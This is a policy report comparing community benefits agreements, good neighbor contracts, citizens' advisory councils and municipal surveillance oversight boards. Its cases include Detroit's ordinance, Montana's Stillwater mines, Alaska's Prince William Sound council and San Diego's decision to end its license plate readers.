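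Over the next three months, the state's environmental agency cited Stellantis for three air quality violations. Its investigators found that the company had piped equipment incorrectly, so untreated fumes went outside. The city then marked the company's promise to obey the law as off track in three successive reports, but its enforcement committee never referred Stellantis to the city council. The company agreed to pay about $283,000, all of it to the state. The state could have punished these violations without a benefits agreement, so the promise had no visible effect beyond the off-track marking in the city's reports.

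### What the compliance reports count

*Community Benefits Ordinance Biannual Report* (Zander, 2025) gives the department's latest figures for every project up to December 2025. Of the 620 commitments, developers had completed 254 (41%), and the department rated another 236 as on track. Work had not started on 126. The other four were off track, all at the former Herman Kiefer hospital complex.

The off-track rate of less than 1% does not measure how long people have been waiting. Developers had completed 178 of the 318 commitments, or 56%, for the ten developments dated 2017 to 2019. One of the ten, a mixed-use project called the Mid, had started none of its 26 commitments because construction had not begun. Its neighbors have avoided construction disruption but have gone more than six years without the promised public space.

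A local hiring commitment can also count as completed when residents hold only a minority of the jobs. The Detroit Pistons basketball team had fulfilled all 24 of its commitments for a new practice facility, including one to comply with local hiring rules. It reported creating 280 jobs, of which Detroiters held 54. The team also renovated more than 60 basketball courts and gave residents over 170,000 free tickets, which are easier to see and count than a hiring policy.

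Other Detroit projects have also fallen short on local hiring. A separate mayoral order requires Detroiters to make up at least 51% of the workforce on certain publicly funded construction projects. The local news site BridgeDetroit reported that none of the 35 projects the city tracked met the requirement, and that residents worked only 32% of construction hours in 2024.

The developer of Michigan and Church Street, a housing and retail project, promised a neighborhood patrol but later decided that the police would provide enough security. Residents also complained about contractors' parking. Even so, the city's summary lists none of the project's 62 commitments as off track.

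These reports cannot show what would have happened without the agreements, a difficulty Marantz also faced in Los Angeles. Berglund's analysis of Detroit's first ten projects found that at least 20% of the benefits duplicated existing policies. The developers of the hospital expansion valued their benefits at more than $600 million. The Sugar Law Center, which monitors the ordinance, put the true value at about $9 million because the larger figure included existing programs and nonbinding promises. One of the benefits was 50 free-tuition scholarships, although two programs in the city already offered something similar.

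A large benefits package may also look small beside the subsidy a project receives. The city valued the benefits package for District Detroit, a $1.5 billion group of downtown buildings, at $167 million, which critics compared with the project's $800 million in tax incentives. By December 2025, the developers had completed 14 of their 100 commitments and had not started 50.

The anniversary review is more positive about the agreements. It argues that they improve the conditions behind good health, such as housing, work and education, and it shows how varied the benefits have become. A 2018 agreement offers neighbors help paying for window cleaning after a demolition. The 2024 hospital agreement includes $2 million for home repairs, $500,000 for rental assistance and a new community land trust.

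The Network for Public Health Law wrote the review with three local partners, including the Sugar Law Center and another group that campaigned over the ordinance. The review is a useful catalog of promises, but its results come from the city's own compliance reports, so it does not test whether the city's ratings are right.

### Amendments and the tenth year

In 2021 Detroit's city council raised the minimum number of public meetings from one to five, required notice to residents across a wider area and gave each advisory council a non-voting seat on the enforcement committee. It rejected a proposal to lower the threshold from $75 million to $50 million. Advocates had supported the lower threshold in *17 Proposed Amendments to the City of Detroit Community Benefits Ordinance*, their response to a council survey in 2019.

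Large projects can fall just outside the threshold. Axios' *Cracks in community benefits law prompt potential for new change* (2022) reported on a $71 million plan by NorthPoint Development to redevelop a former car company headquarters. Residents asked the city council to make the company negotiate benefits before it got any public money, but the council approved $32.7 million in tax incentives without an agreement. The process also did not apply to a $400 million Amazon distribution center, because it received no city tax incentives and Amazon paid market value for the land.

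Criticism of the ordinance now also comes from within the city council. In late 2025 the council approved tax incentives for a soccer stadium whose owners had negotiated a benefits agreement. According to WRIF's *Detroit City Council approves $198M stadium project* (2025), council member Gabriela Santiago-Romero said the ordinance fails to deliver what residents deserve. She would rather tax arenas and spend the revenue on communities, which would require a change in state law. The same year, a planned practice facility for a women's basketball team received tax breaks and, according to BridgeDetroit, avoided the benefits process entirely.

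The largest recent case is the Renaissance Center, a group of riverfront towers that the property company Bedrock and General Motors want to redevelop for $2.24 billion. They are seeking $473 million in additional tax incentives (Kast and Falconer, 2026, *Renaissance Center redevelopment plan seeks $473M in additional tax incentives*). In early November, eight of the nine advisory council members signed a letter supporting the benefits agreement (Cunningham, 2026, *RenCen project*). The city council approved key parts of the plan by seven votes to two on November 24, after hours of debate and public comment (Ulcinaite, 2026, *Detroit City Council approves $2.2B Renaissance Center redevelopment plan to move forward*). The near-unanimous letter might mean that residents bargained well, or that the city chose agreeable members. It will take years to build up a record of whether the promised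 benefits are delivered.

### The agreements side by side

The table applies the five questions to the three cases with enough public detail to answer them. The last row shows what each agreement delivered.

| | Los Angeles entertainment district (2001) | Bronx ice center (2013) | Detroit ordinance (since 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a party? | Developer and community groups | Developers and 25 community groups | Developer and city |
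| What does the company promise? | Fixed sums for parks, loose goals for jobs, a vague duty on housing | Living wages, local hiring, $8 million toward community space | Varies from pest control to multimillion-dollar housing funds |
| Who can check it? | City and coalition, using reports that came late or never | Community working group helps carry out the agreement | City department, using forms that developers fill in |
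| Who can compel it? | Coalition or city | Community groups, and workers over unpaid living wages | City only |
| What survives a sale or change? | Duties bind later owners, but the city capped housing payments in 2005 | 99-year term | One project left the process when its scope changed |
| What did it deliver? | Most firm promises, with unclear added value | No lease by 2017 | 41% of commitments complete by December 2025 |

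The Los Angeles and Bronx coalitions have the strongest legal rights in the table. Detroit's residents have weaker rights, but their city regularly publishes an account of every promise, which Los Angeles never managed to do. A private right to sue is hard to use without such records, but the records are of little help to residents if they have to rely on the city to act on them.

### How far the evidence reaches

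This evidence comes from a handful of agreements, which researchers mostly chose because they were famous. The Los Angeles agreement attracted attention as a model, so its results may be better than usual, while New York's agreements attracted attention through controversy, so their results may be worse. Studies chosen this way probably miss ordinary agreements that succeeded or failed without much publicity. Marantz adds that the Los Angeles agreement was arguably the country's first, and that later coalitions may have fixed its faults. He also measured mainly what he could express in dollars, which leaves out any lasting strength the coalition gained from organizing.

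The Detroit research has a different bias. Saha and colleagues interviewed seven people, five of whom had served on advisory councils, and did not set out to collect developers' views. The city's figures have the opposite bias because they start with what developers report about themselves.

No study compared a set of projects that had agreements with similar projects that did not. Metropolitan Lofts is a single building, and it differs from the entertainment district in size and funding. A researcher could run a better test in Detroit by comparing subsidized projects worth slightly less than the $75 million threshold with those worth slightly more, and counting the local jobs, affordable homes and complaints at each. But a developer could plan a $74 million project to avoid the process, and the two groups would then no longer be alike.

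## Long-running agreements around mines and oil terminals

An agreement about a continuing operation needs a way to spot problems and settle disputes decades after the signing. A developer can fulfill a promise of a park by building it, but a mine can pollute a river in any year it operates, and an AI system can change long after people have agreed to its use. A contract at two Montana mines and an advisory council at an Alaskan oil terminal have both lasted long enough to show how such an agreement can work. Indigenous peoples in Canada have made similar agreements with mining companies, usually from a stronger legal position.

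### The Stillwater mines

Stillwater Mining Company produces palladium and platinum in rural Montana. In the 1990s it wanted to expand one mine and open another. The Northern Plains Resource Council, a statewide organization that ranchers helped found, and two local affiliates opposed the plans. According to the council's *The Story of the Good Neighbor Agreement*, a 1992 lawsuit over the new mine failed because the state legislature weakened the water quality law it relied on.

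The groups sued again in 1999, over the expansion, but then wrote to the company offering to negotiate. It accepted within two weeks. The World Resources Institute's *Community Benefits Snapshot* reports that the chief executive wanted to avoid production delays from legal challenges. The talks took about a year, and Northern Plains spent at least 3,000 hours of staff time and $63,000 for outside experts. In May 2000 the groups agreed to drop the lawsuit, and the company agreed to meet water standards stricter than the law's, bus its workers, and limit worker housing and future waste sites.

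The contract's current text, Stillwater Mining Company and Northern Plains Resource Council's *Good Neighbor Agreement* (2023), requires the company to hand over all data, studies and audits produced under the agreement. The company can label trade secrets confidential but must still show them to the groups' designated representatives, who can challenge the label in court. The representatives can also inspect the mines, usually with a day's notice, and take their own water samples.

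For most audits and studies, the company pays an outside specialist whom both sides choose. If they can't agree, each side nominates three candidates and may strike out two of the other side's. A random draw then decides among the remaining candidates, who may be as few as one from each side.

The company also reimburses the groups for their own consultants, laboratory tests and travel. An accountant chosen by the groups manages the account, and arbitrators can settle disputes over bills. The contract limits these payments to $135,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, but the World Resources Institute puts the approved budget for 2024 at about $523,000. The company can't cut off the basic funding over an expert's findings it dislikes, but it can more easily refuse amounts above the limit because the two sides negotiate the budget every year.

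Each mine has an oversight committee with two members from the company and two from the groups, so neither side can outvote the other. If the committee can't reach a majority within 120 days, the dispute can go to binding arbitration. But an award binds the company only up to fixed caps, such as $1 million a year for new technology and $100,000 a year at each mine for water monitoring. If an award exceeds a cap, the groups get a chance to address the company's board of directors about the rest.

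If the company fails to perform a duty that leaves it no discretion, the groups can ask a Montana court for specific performance. The contract states that money may not be an adequate remedy, which helps the groups because courts often reject such requests on the ground that money would be enough.

Some of the contract's strongest clauses set trigger levels for water pollution. When a measurement passes one, the company must act, and the groups don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If nutrients pass the second level, the company must treat the water until they fall below that level, spending up to $500,000 a year. The contract sets no spending limit at the third level.

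Nitrogen levels in groundwater rose near both mines. The parties amended the contract in 2014 and 2023 to add groundwater monitoring and earlier responses. In 2015 the company put liners on its waste rock piles because, according to the World Resources Institute, nitrogen had been escaping into the river. That doesn't fit well with the institute's statement that monitoring has caught problems "well before they impact the rivers". The agreement gave the groups a way to tighten the rules after pollution occurred, but it did not prevent the pollution.

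### What the Montana groups gave up

The groups may still comment on new permits and speak at hearings. But if they challenge a permit in court, the company can suspend the related parts of the agreement, and it can end them if the case is still unresolved after 18 months. If the groups challenge a mine's discharge permit, for example, they could lose the water program, their inspections and their funding at that mine. The company can end the entire agreement if the groups argue in court that these termination clauses are invalid.

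The groups must also withhold data showing that the company has broken the agreement from the public for 60 days if the oversight committee has approved a plan to fix the problem. This rule does not cover repeated problems or violations of environmental law. Other residents cannot enforce the agreement, because it excludes third-party beneficiaries.

The World Resources Institute found that the agreement's first 24 years brought no arbitration and no environmental lawsuits, which it counts as a major achievement. People on both sides told the institute that they had come to trust each other. But suing may also have become too expensive for the groups, and we can't tell from the record which explanation is right.

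The agreement's survival through changes of ownership is better evidence in its favor. Russia's Norilsk Nickel bought a majority stake in 2003, and South Africa's Sibanye bought the company in 2017. The contract binds successors, and the company had to record a summary in the county land records so that buyers would know about it. The institute also credits mine managers who stayed through the changes.

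The work is hard to sustain. Volunteers on the oversight committees spend as much as 10 to 20 hours a week on it. Climate and Community Institute's *Enduring mining oversight and mitigation through a focused Good Neighbor Agreement* adds that engineering costs have risen sharply and that the two sides still disagree about the cost of closing the mines. Some neighbors also think the groups are holding back the local economy. The groups have never claimed to speak for everyone, and the contract's main promises do not concern jobs. The company announced hundreds of layoffs in 2024, and a union representing about 420 workers settled a month-long strike in October 2026 (Lloyd 2026, *Union representing Sibanye-Stillwater mine workers ends strike*).

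### The Prince William Sound council

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The following February a citizens' group, now called the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC), signed a contract with Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which runs the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and its terminal at Valdez. Six months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which called for citizens' councils at two Alaskan oil terminals. The act followed the model of the Sullom Voe terminal in Scotland's Shetland Islands, where industry, government and residents already oversaw operations together.

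The Act describes the councils' function as "advisory only" and bars them from suing anyone over matters under this part of the law, except to enforce a contract. But it protects their funding. Terminal and tanker operators must have approved plans for dealing with oil spills, and the approval is effective only while the operators fund the council.

The Act also allows a contract like Alyeska's in place of the council it describes, as long as the company keeps paying and the federal government certifies each year that the citizens' group broadly represents the area. If Alyeska stopped paying, it would lose this exemption and put its spill plans at risk.

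The council's firmest rights are the ones in its contract, because the Act treats two other duties as satisfied while the contract and certification are in place. One requires federal agencies to consult a council before they act on matters such as terminal permits. The other requires a joint body of industry and government officials to explain in writing why it rejects a council's advice.

PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* lists those rights as access to the company's facilities, guaranteed annual funding and "absolute independence". The funding began at $2 million a year and now exceeds $4 million. The parties renegotiate the funding every three years, which leaves Alyeska some influence over the amount. The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline, according to PWSRCAC's *About the Council*.

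The oil industry funds PWSRCAC, but the council has still sided against an oil company in court. PWSRCAC and Cook Inlet Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2008), filed in a Supreme Court case over the spill, supported the people who had won damages against Exxon, whose parent company also has a stake in the pipeline. One brief can't prove that the council is independent in everything, but a council controlled by the industry would have been unlikely to file it.

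The money also pays for technical work. Since 1993 the council has tested mussels and sediment for oil pollution, so it can check the industry's data against its own. PWSRCAC's *Long Range Planning* gives a 2025 budget of $150,460 for this program. The council also budgeted $105,000 in 2026 to review spill plans.

### What happened to the council's advice

The council's expertise has not always settled disputes. It could pay for research and keep arguing its case, but the state decided what went into the terminal's spill plan. For example, the council hired an engineer, Craig Benson, to study the liners meant to contain oil leaking from the terminal's storage tanks. Benson reported in November 2022, and the council then paid for meetings where he could explain his findings to Alyeska and regulators. PWSRCAC's *Secondary Containment Liner Contract Change Order Approval* records that the board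 was still pursuing the issue in November 2024, when it decided to ask the state for an informal review of a condition on liner inspections in the newly approved plan.

In 2026, the federal Bureau of Land Management gave the public 15 days to comment on a proposal to let the pipeline operate for another 30 years, although the existing permission runs until 2034. The council asked for 30 days, and the bureau added a week after pressure from officials. In The Cordova Times' *Some Cordovans express concern over 30-year Alaska Pipeline renewal* (2026), council member David Janka called the result "disappointing but better" and doubted that residents would have any significant influence on the renewal itself.

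Congress said in 1990 that other major American oil terminals should eventually have similar programs, but the Act created only the two in Alaska. In August 2026 a maritime lawyer was still arguing for one on the Gulf Coast (Lewis, 2026, *The Potential Benefits of a Regional Citizens’ Advisory Council*).

### Indigenous agreements in Canada

Canadian mining companies often sign impact and benefit agreements with Indigenous governments or organizations. The company typically offers jobs, business opportunities, payments and a role in environmental oversight in return for their support for the mine. Indigenous peoples enter these negotiations with rights that the Montana groups lacked. Section 35 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982 recognizes Aboriginal and treaty rights. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that governments must consult Indigenous peoples,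 and sometimes accommodate their concerns, before making decisions that could harm rights those peoples claim but have not yet proved in court.

This duty falls on the government and does not give communities a veto. But a court can overturn a permit if the consultation was inadequate, so a company has good reason to reach an agreement first. Inuit in Nunavut have a stronger right. Under their 1993 land claims agreement, a major project generally can't begin until the company and an Inuit organization have an impact and benefit agreement, and an arbitrator can settle the terms if negotiations fail. Detroit's ordinance also makes developers negotiate, but it gives residents no comparable way to obtain a binding contract.

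Companies and Indigenous organizations have kept many of these agreements confidential. This can protect business information and a community's finances, but makes it hard for the next community to learn what it could ask for. Some contracts also restrict criticism. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, a political scientist who has advised Indigenous organizations, warned in a 2010 article on Australian and Canadian agreements that they can limit a community's freedom to use the courts, take part in regulatory reviews or campaign against a project. A community that signs early may give up these options before it knows how much harm the mine will do.

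Public monitoring can make up for some of this secrecy. At the Ekati diamond mine in the Northwest Territories, the company and two governments signed a separate environmental agreement in 1997 that created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency. Indigenous organizations appoint a majority of its directors, and the company provides most of its funding. The agency reviews the mine's environmental data and publishes recommendations, but it can't order the company to follow them. That makes it more like the Alaskan council than the committees at Stillwater, where a deadlock can lead to binding arbitration.

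### What separates strong agreements from weak ones

Kenney, Stohs and colleagues (2004) made the broadest American comparison, in *Evaluating the Use of Good Neighbor Agreements for Environmental and Community Protection*. They examined 13 agreements, many of them with refineries and chemical plants, and judged about ten successful. Community representatives rated the companies an average of 8.3 out of 10 for keeping their commitments.

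These results probably make the agreements look better than they are. Northern Plains commissioned the study, and the researchers did not interview companies. They also dropped cases where they couldn't find a suitable contact, which may have excluded agreements whose community groups had collapsed. The scores are still useful for comparing different kinds of agreement.

| Company | Form of the agreement | Commitments kept, out of 10 | What happened |
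|---|---|---|---|
| Bowie Resources, coal mine | Contract | 10 | Trucks rerouted, but some terms lost in bankruptcy |
| Rohm and Haas, chemical plant | Informal, no signed contract | 9.5 | One toxic emission almost eliminated |
| Rhone-Poulenc, chemical plant | Part of a state permit | 9.5 | Residents gained a role in company planning |
| Stillwater, mines | Contract | 9 | Bus program and continuing oversight |
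| Sun Oil, refinery | Federal court decree | 8 | Pollution equipment installed under constant public pressure |
| Unocal, refinery | Written agreement | 4 | Refinery sold twice, community groups weakened |

The agreement with Rohm and Haas was unenforceable, yet it scored higher than the court decree against Sun Oil, so legal form does not explain the differences in scores. Ohio Citizen Action, the group behind the Rohm and Haas agreement, could start another campaign if the company broke it. In a separate campaign against AK Steel, the group's supporters wrote more than 30,000 letters, and the company committed $65 million to air pollution controls. Kenney and colleagues still recommend binding contracts, because a company may stop cooperating.

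Unocal's agreement shows why a contract may not be enough. Two groups that negotiated it grew weaker, and the refinery changed hands twice. Some money reached the community and the emergency warning equipment was installed, but the researchers expected many other promises to go unmet. Stillwater has also had several owners, but its community groups still have staff, money and a regular place on the oversight committees.

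Guaranteed funding matters most when an agreement is complicated. The researchers thought Stillwater would have achieved noticeably less if the company had not helped pay for oversight. Yet three groups elsewhere, with combined annual budgets of less than $20,000, won notable improvements. The researchers advise small groups to ask for payments up front or one-time actions, because these need less checking.

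A good compliance score means little without monitoring data. Residents of Boulder, Colorado, rated a drug company's compliance at 7.8, but their group later dissolved and left very little monitoring data to support the rating. In Richmond, California, a Chevron refinery installed leak-resistant valves and helped establish a health center. But residents never got the air monitoring they had negotiated for the edge of the site, and long-term funding for the health center fell through as residents' attention moved elsewhere. Their representatives still gave the company 9.5, which the study's lead author considered generous.

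A company can also keep its commitments under a poor agreement. In Norco, Louisiana, Shell agreed to pay for families living beside its plants to move. A technical consultant gave Shell the highest rating for keeping its commitments, but families later found the money hard to obtain and too low. The agreement also did not address their long-term health care.

Prior legal rights help a community be heard, but O'Faircheallaigh's work suggests that they don't determine the terms it obtains. *Negotiations in the Indigenous World* (2016) compares 45 negotiations between Aboriginal peoples and mining companies in Australia, and examines detailed cases from Australia and Canada. Groups negotiating under the same Australian law obtained very different terms, and those with strong regional political organizations tended to do better. O'Faircheallaigh rated what the contracts promised, so the comparison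 cannot show whether families became healthier or better off.

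## Advisory councils and surveillance boards: what happened to their advice

Unlike the groups at the Stillwater mines, people recorded by police cameras have not signed a contract they can enforce, and few of them ever deal with the company that makes the cameras. More than 20 American cities and counties have given them a say by passing surveillance laws known as CCOPS, after Community Control Over Police Surveillance, a campaign the American Civil Liberties Union launched in 2016. The laws cover AI tools such as automated license plate readers, which photograph passing vehicles and store each one's plate number, make, color and location in a searchable database. San Diego and Oakland also have volunteer boards that advise on each tool before elected officials vote, so their advice can be compared with the officials' decisions.

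### From impact report to annual review

San Diego's Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance sets out the usual steps in detail. Under San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), which amended the law, a department that wants a new tool must first write an impact report and a use policy. The report covers the tool's cost, its likely effects on civil rights, its record in other cities, the alternatives the department considered, and any algorithm that processes the data. The policy sets out who may use the tool, for what purposes, and how long they may keep the data. The department must also hold a public meeting for every council district where it plans to use the tool.

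The Privacy Advisory Board then has 90 days to recommend approval, ask for changes, object or take no position. Its review is only advisory under the ordinance, although Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) describes the board as approving new tools. The city council must consider the advice and may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the policy will protect civil rights, and that no effective alternative would be cheaper and less intrusive.

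Each year the department reports on how it used the tool, including complaints and the results of internal audits. The board advises whether to continue, change or stop using it, and the council can then change or cancel the policy. If the council does nothing, the policy stays in force. Anyone the city surveils in violation of the policy can sue, but the city first gets 30 days to fix the problem.

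### San Diego's first streetlight cameras

The ordinance grew out of a 2016 project in which San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that would collect data on traffic and parking. Police took more than a year to realize that about 3,000 of the streetlights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), which reposts a San Diego Union-Tribune article. PANA works with immigrants and refugees and belongs to the TRUST SD Coalition, which formed to oppose the cameras.

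The footage later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. But nobody had told residents that the police were watching it, and the mayor had the whole system shut off in 2020.

The coalition then wrote the ordinance with council member Monica Montgomery Steppe. They had help from Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission and told the San Diego Reader that the law drew mostly on Oakland's experience. Council members began to narrow the ordinance before it passed. Voice of San Diego reported that they voted 5–4 to exempt police officers working on federal task forces and to cap the legal fees a successful plaintiff could recover.

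### The board's first advice

San Diego's new privacy board began work in March 2023. A month later the police told it they wanted 500 new streetlight cameras combined with license plate readers. In June the members present voted unanimously to recommend that the city council reject the plan, but two members who had drafted an opinion in favor of the cameras were absent, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023).

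Most of the board's objections were about missing information. In its draft memo, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the board complained that the police had not named the company that would supply the plate readers, so nobody could check how that company shared data. The police had offered no real alternatives and no research on whether the cameras worked. The board also warned that the vague, open-ended list of permitted uses could lead to "scope creep". It had offered to help the police fix the documents but received no reply.

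The council approved the plan anyway in August 2023, voting 7–2 for the cameras and 6–3 for the plate readers, according to Government Technology. They were the first technologies to complete the review process (City of San Diego, 2023). The contract for the readers went to Flock Safety, which runs plate readers for police departments across the country.

### How the council narrowed the law

The ordinance originally gave departments one year to get every existing surveillance tool approved. Few met the deadline, and in summer 2023 the council extended it by three years. Mayor Todd Gloria argued that the law covered far too much. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) reports that the city had found more than 300 technologies that fit the law's definition, including Google Maps and software for email newsletters.

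This was a fair complaint, and the board's leaders, Anyanetu and Parsi (2023), wrote in *Amendments to the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology Ordinance* that they appreciated the effort to make the law clearer. But the amendments that the council passed 6–2 in January 2024 went well beyond newsletters, exempting police databases and the fixed security cameras that guard city property. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Martinez (2024) called the vote a "stunning reversal" in *San Diego City Council Breaks TRUST*. The board did win one point when the council kept its review period at 90 days, after board members testified that the cut to 60 days sought by the mayor's office would be unworkable.

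At the same meeting, council member Raul Campillo added an exemption for software that police use to analyze data from tools the council has already approved or exempted. Another member, Sean Elo-Rivera, objected that such software could make an approved tool much more powerful.

In December 2025 the police acquired Flock Nova, a platform that combines records from sources such as plate readers and emergency calls. The city treated it as exempt and did not tell the board, the council or the public. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) revealed the contract. The board's chair, Tim Blood, did not dispute the exemption but asked for a part in future decisions about what counts as surveillance. The police told Axios that they were not using the platform.

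### "Cease the use"

In April 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to approve, with changes, the police department's annual report on all its surveillance tools. The board's *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) also raised concerns about weak measures of whether the tools worked. By November the board had become much tougher on the plate readers. An earlier draft of its memo recommended approving them on condition that the police made certain changes. After long discussion and several amendments, the members unanimously recommended instead that the city "cease the use" of the readers until the police had made the changes, according to the board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026).

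Both versions were conditional, but the draft would have left the readers running in the meantime, while the final memo would have switched them off.

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Amended 2025* (2025) lists four things the police had to do:

1. Get a written statement from Flock that it had followed the city's policy and had not shared the data or suffered any breach beyond those already reported.
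2. Have a qualified person regularly review Flock's security audits. The audit that Flock had provided did not cover privacy.
3. Summarize the public's complaints and answer them.
4. Set out in writing how the police and the city's technology department divided responsibility for the system.

There was good reason to ask for the statement from Flock. A configuration error had let other California police agencies search San Diego's data for nearly three weeks, which Tamrat dates from December 29, 2023, to January 17, 2024.

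The city's website suggested that the board's view would count for more than usual. According to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*, the readers could stay in use only if the annual report was approved at several meetings, with the board's meeting listed first. The board refused to approve the report, and a week later the council's public safety committee unanimously disregarded its advice.

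The full council took up the question in December 2025. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) describes nearly six hours of debate and testimony, mostly from opponents of the readers. The police credited the readers with helping in more than 600 investigations and 420 arrests, and pointed to a 20% fall in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024. The board had already explained that such figures were hard to judge because, for example, the annual report listed 11 homicide cases in which the readers had helped without giving the total number of homicides. The fall in thefts also proves little without a comparison with similar cities that had no readers. The council approved the readers by 5–3, the streetlight cameras by 6–2, and the other 52 surveillance policies unanimously.

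### Why San Diego reversed itself

On November 16, 2026, the same council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the use of the readers. Police officers lost access by noon the next day, and Flock disconnected its services by the end of the week. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a network of this kind. The vote stopped an AI tool from tracking drivers who had never used it, which no data center agreement could have done.

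The order in which council members changed sides helps explain why. Three had voted against the readers in December 2025. In June 2026 a majority still voted to keep the Flock contract. By October, Kent Lee and Stephen Whitburn had moved from support to opposition, which gave opponents five of the nine votes. McWhinney (2026) reported Whitburn's switch on October 13 in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*. A week later the council's budget committee voted 4–0 to stop using the readers.

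Both men attributed their change of mind to fear in the city. Lee said people worried that the data could be used against them. Whitburn cited families' fears that the cameras were helping the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. The mayor had said that the city did not share plate data with federal immigration agencies, but by then that assurance no longer satisfied enough council members.

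Five votes might not have been enough, because Gloria supported the readers and, as PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026), also a Union-Tribune article, notes, the council would need six votes to override a veto. An approved policy stays in force until the council changes it, so a veto that was not overridden would probably have kept the readers on.

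Then, on November 12, *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026) revealed that police had used the system in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. They suspected the officer of having a sexual relationship with the victim. Campillo and Marni von Wilpert both stopped supporting the readers. The mayor announced the next day that he would not use his veto, and the council president moved the annual review forward from December.

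So the report of misuse probably made the result certain and nearly unanimous, but campaigning and the fear of immigration enforcement had created the majority a month earlier. The campaign was also national. KPBS counted 20 places that had rejected, disabled or canceled Flock systems in 2025.

Four of the members who ended the program had voted for it the year before, so a change of membership in the November 2026 election cannot explain the result. Members may have had voters in mind, but in public they cited fear, trust and cost.

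The press quoted some council members explaining their votes, and none of them credited the Privacy Advisory Board. The board still mattered indirectly, because campaigners could cite its official finding that the city was not complying with its own law. The ordinance's annual review also gave the council a regular occasion to cancel the program. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) confirms that the council acted through that review. The council also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras, while keeping dozens of other police tools.

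The misuse also supports a warning the board gave in 2023, before the city bought the system, when it asked for a complete list of allowed uses. A reporter found the problem three years later. The police insisted that tracking the officer and the victim was allowed, because their policy did not limit the readers to criminal investigations. The department had used the readers in six such internal investigations. In 2025 the mayor had defended the program by saying that the city logged and reviewed every search, but reviewers will not flag a search that the police consider permitted.

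The board still exists despite all this. All seven members attended its February 2026 meeting, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026).

### Oakland's unsigned contract

Oakland has the longer history. Its Privacy Advisory Commission began in 2016, after protests over a planned surveillance center at the city's port, and the city passed its surveillance ordinance in 2018. The commission's successes include two bans that it supported and the city council passed, one on city use of facial recognition in 2019 and one on predictive policing software in early 2021.

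On Flock cameras, however, the council went against the commission's advice. In the fall of 2025 the commission opposed a police plan to renew and expand the city's network of nearly 300 cameras, and a council committee then split evenly on the plan. In December the full council approved a $2.25 million contract 7–1.

Eight months later, the city had still not signed the Flock contract, as the police confirmed to a local writer who covers council meetings. Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), an interview with that writer, explains that a council vote only authorizes city staff to sign. The cameras were still running, possibly under an older arrangement with the California Highway Patrol. But the new features that the police had described as necessary, including 40 to 50 cameras that officers could turn and zoom, had not arrived.

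The interview includes two guesses about the cause of the delay, a pending lawsuit or a gap between what Flock promised in public and what it would put in writing. No evidence connects the delay to the commission's advice. Judged by the votes alone, the commission lost completely, but much of what it opposed had not happened.

### What a record of votes can prove

Council votes can show that a board's advice was not binding. San Diego's council approved license plate readers in 2023 and again in 2025 against its advisory board's recommendation, and Oakland's council did much the same. It is harder to tell from votes how much influence the advice had.

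Whether a city appears to have followed a board's advice can depend on when the two are compared. In January 2026, a comparison for San Diego would have shown that the council rejected the board's advice to stop using the readers. A comparison in December 2026 would show that the city had stopped using them, but neither comparison would show whether the board had persuaded anyone.

Council votes also don't reflect changes the police make to a policy beforehand. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Revised ALPR* (October 2025), a draft memo on the policy for license plate readers, praised "substantial improvements" in the department's text. In its final memo on the annual report, the board thanked the police for working closely with it. If the police added a limit on data sharing because the board asked for it, the limit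 protects drivers even though the council later overrode the board on everything else. Times of San Diego reported that the board had identified 31 policy and product changes. Checking how many the police adopted would reveal more about the board's influence than the council's final vote does.

It is also possible to overestimate a board's influence, because a council that follows a recommendation to approve might have approved anyway. Some decisions, as with Flock Nova, never reach a board and so don't appear in the record. A stronger test would compare similar cities with and without privacy boards to see whether those with boards buy fewer tools, write stricter policies or cancel contracts sooner. The wave of Flock cancellations would be a good place to try this.

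### Disclosure without a vote

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police department to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and accept public comments for 45 days. The department can then proceed without the city council's approval, regardless of the comments.

The city's inspector general for the police reviewed the results in 2022 and found that the department had largely met the law's literal requirements. But many of its policies used the same general language and grouped different technologies together, which made it hard to learn how any one technology worked. The department rejected most of the inspector general's 15 recommendations. In 2025 the city council passed amendments requiring more detail, including about outside agencies' access to the data. New Yorkers can now find out more about police surveillance than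 they could in 2019, but the law still gives neither them nor their council a way to refuse a tool.

Voters can also weaken laws that give elected officials a vote on surveillance technology. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance required its Board of Supervisors to approve surveillance technology before the police could use it. In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police try a new technology for a year before they seek approval. Opponents often describe such laws as the work of activists, and this vote shows that the wider public does not always want stricter oversight.

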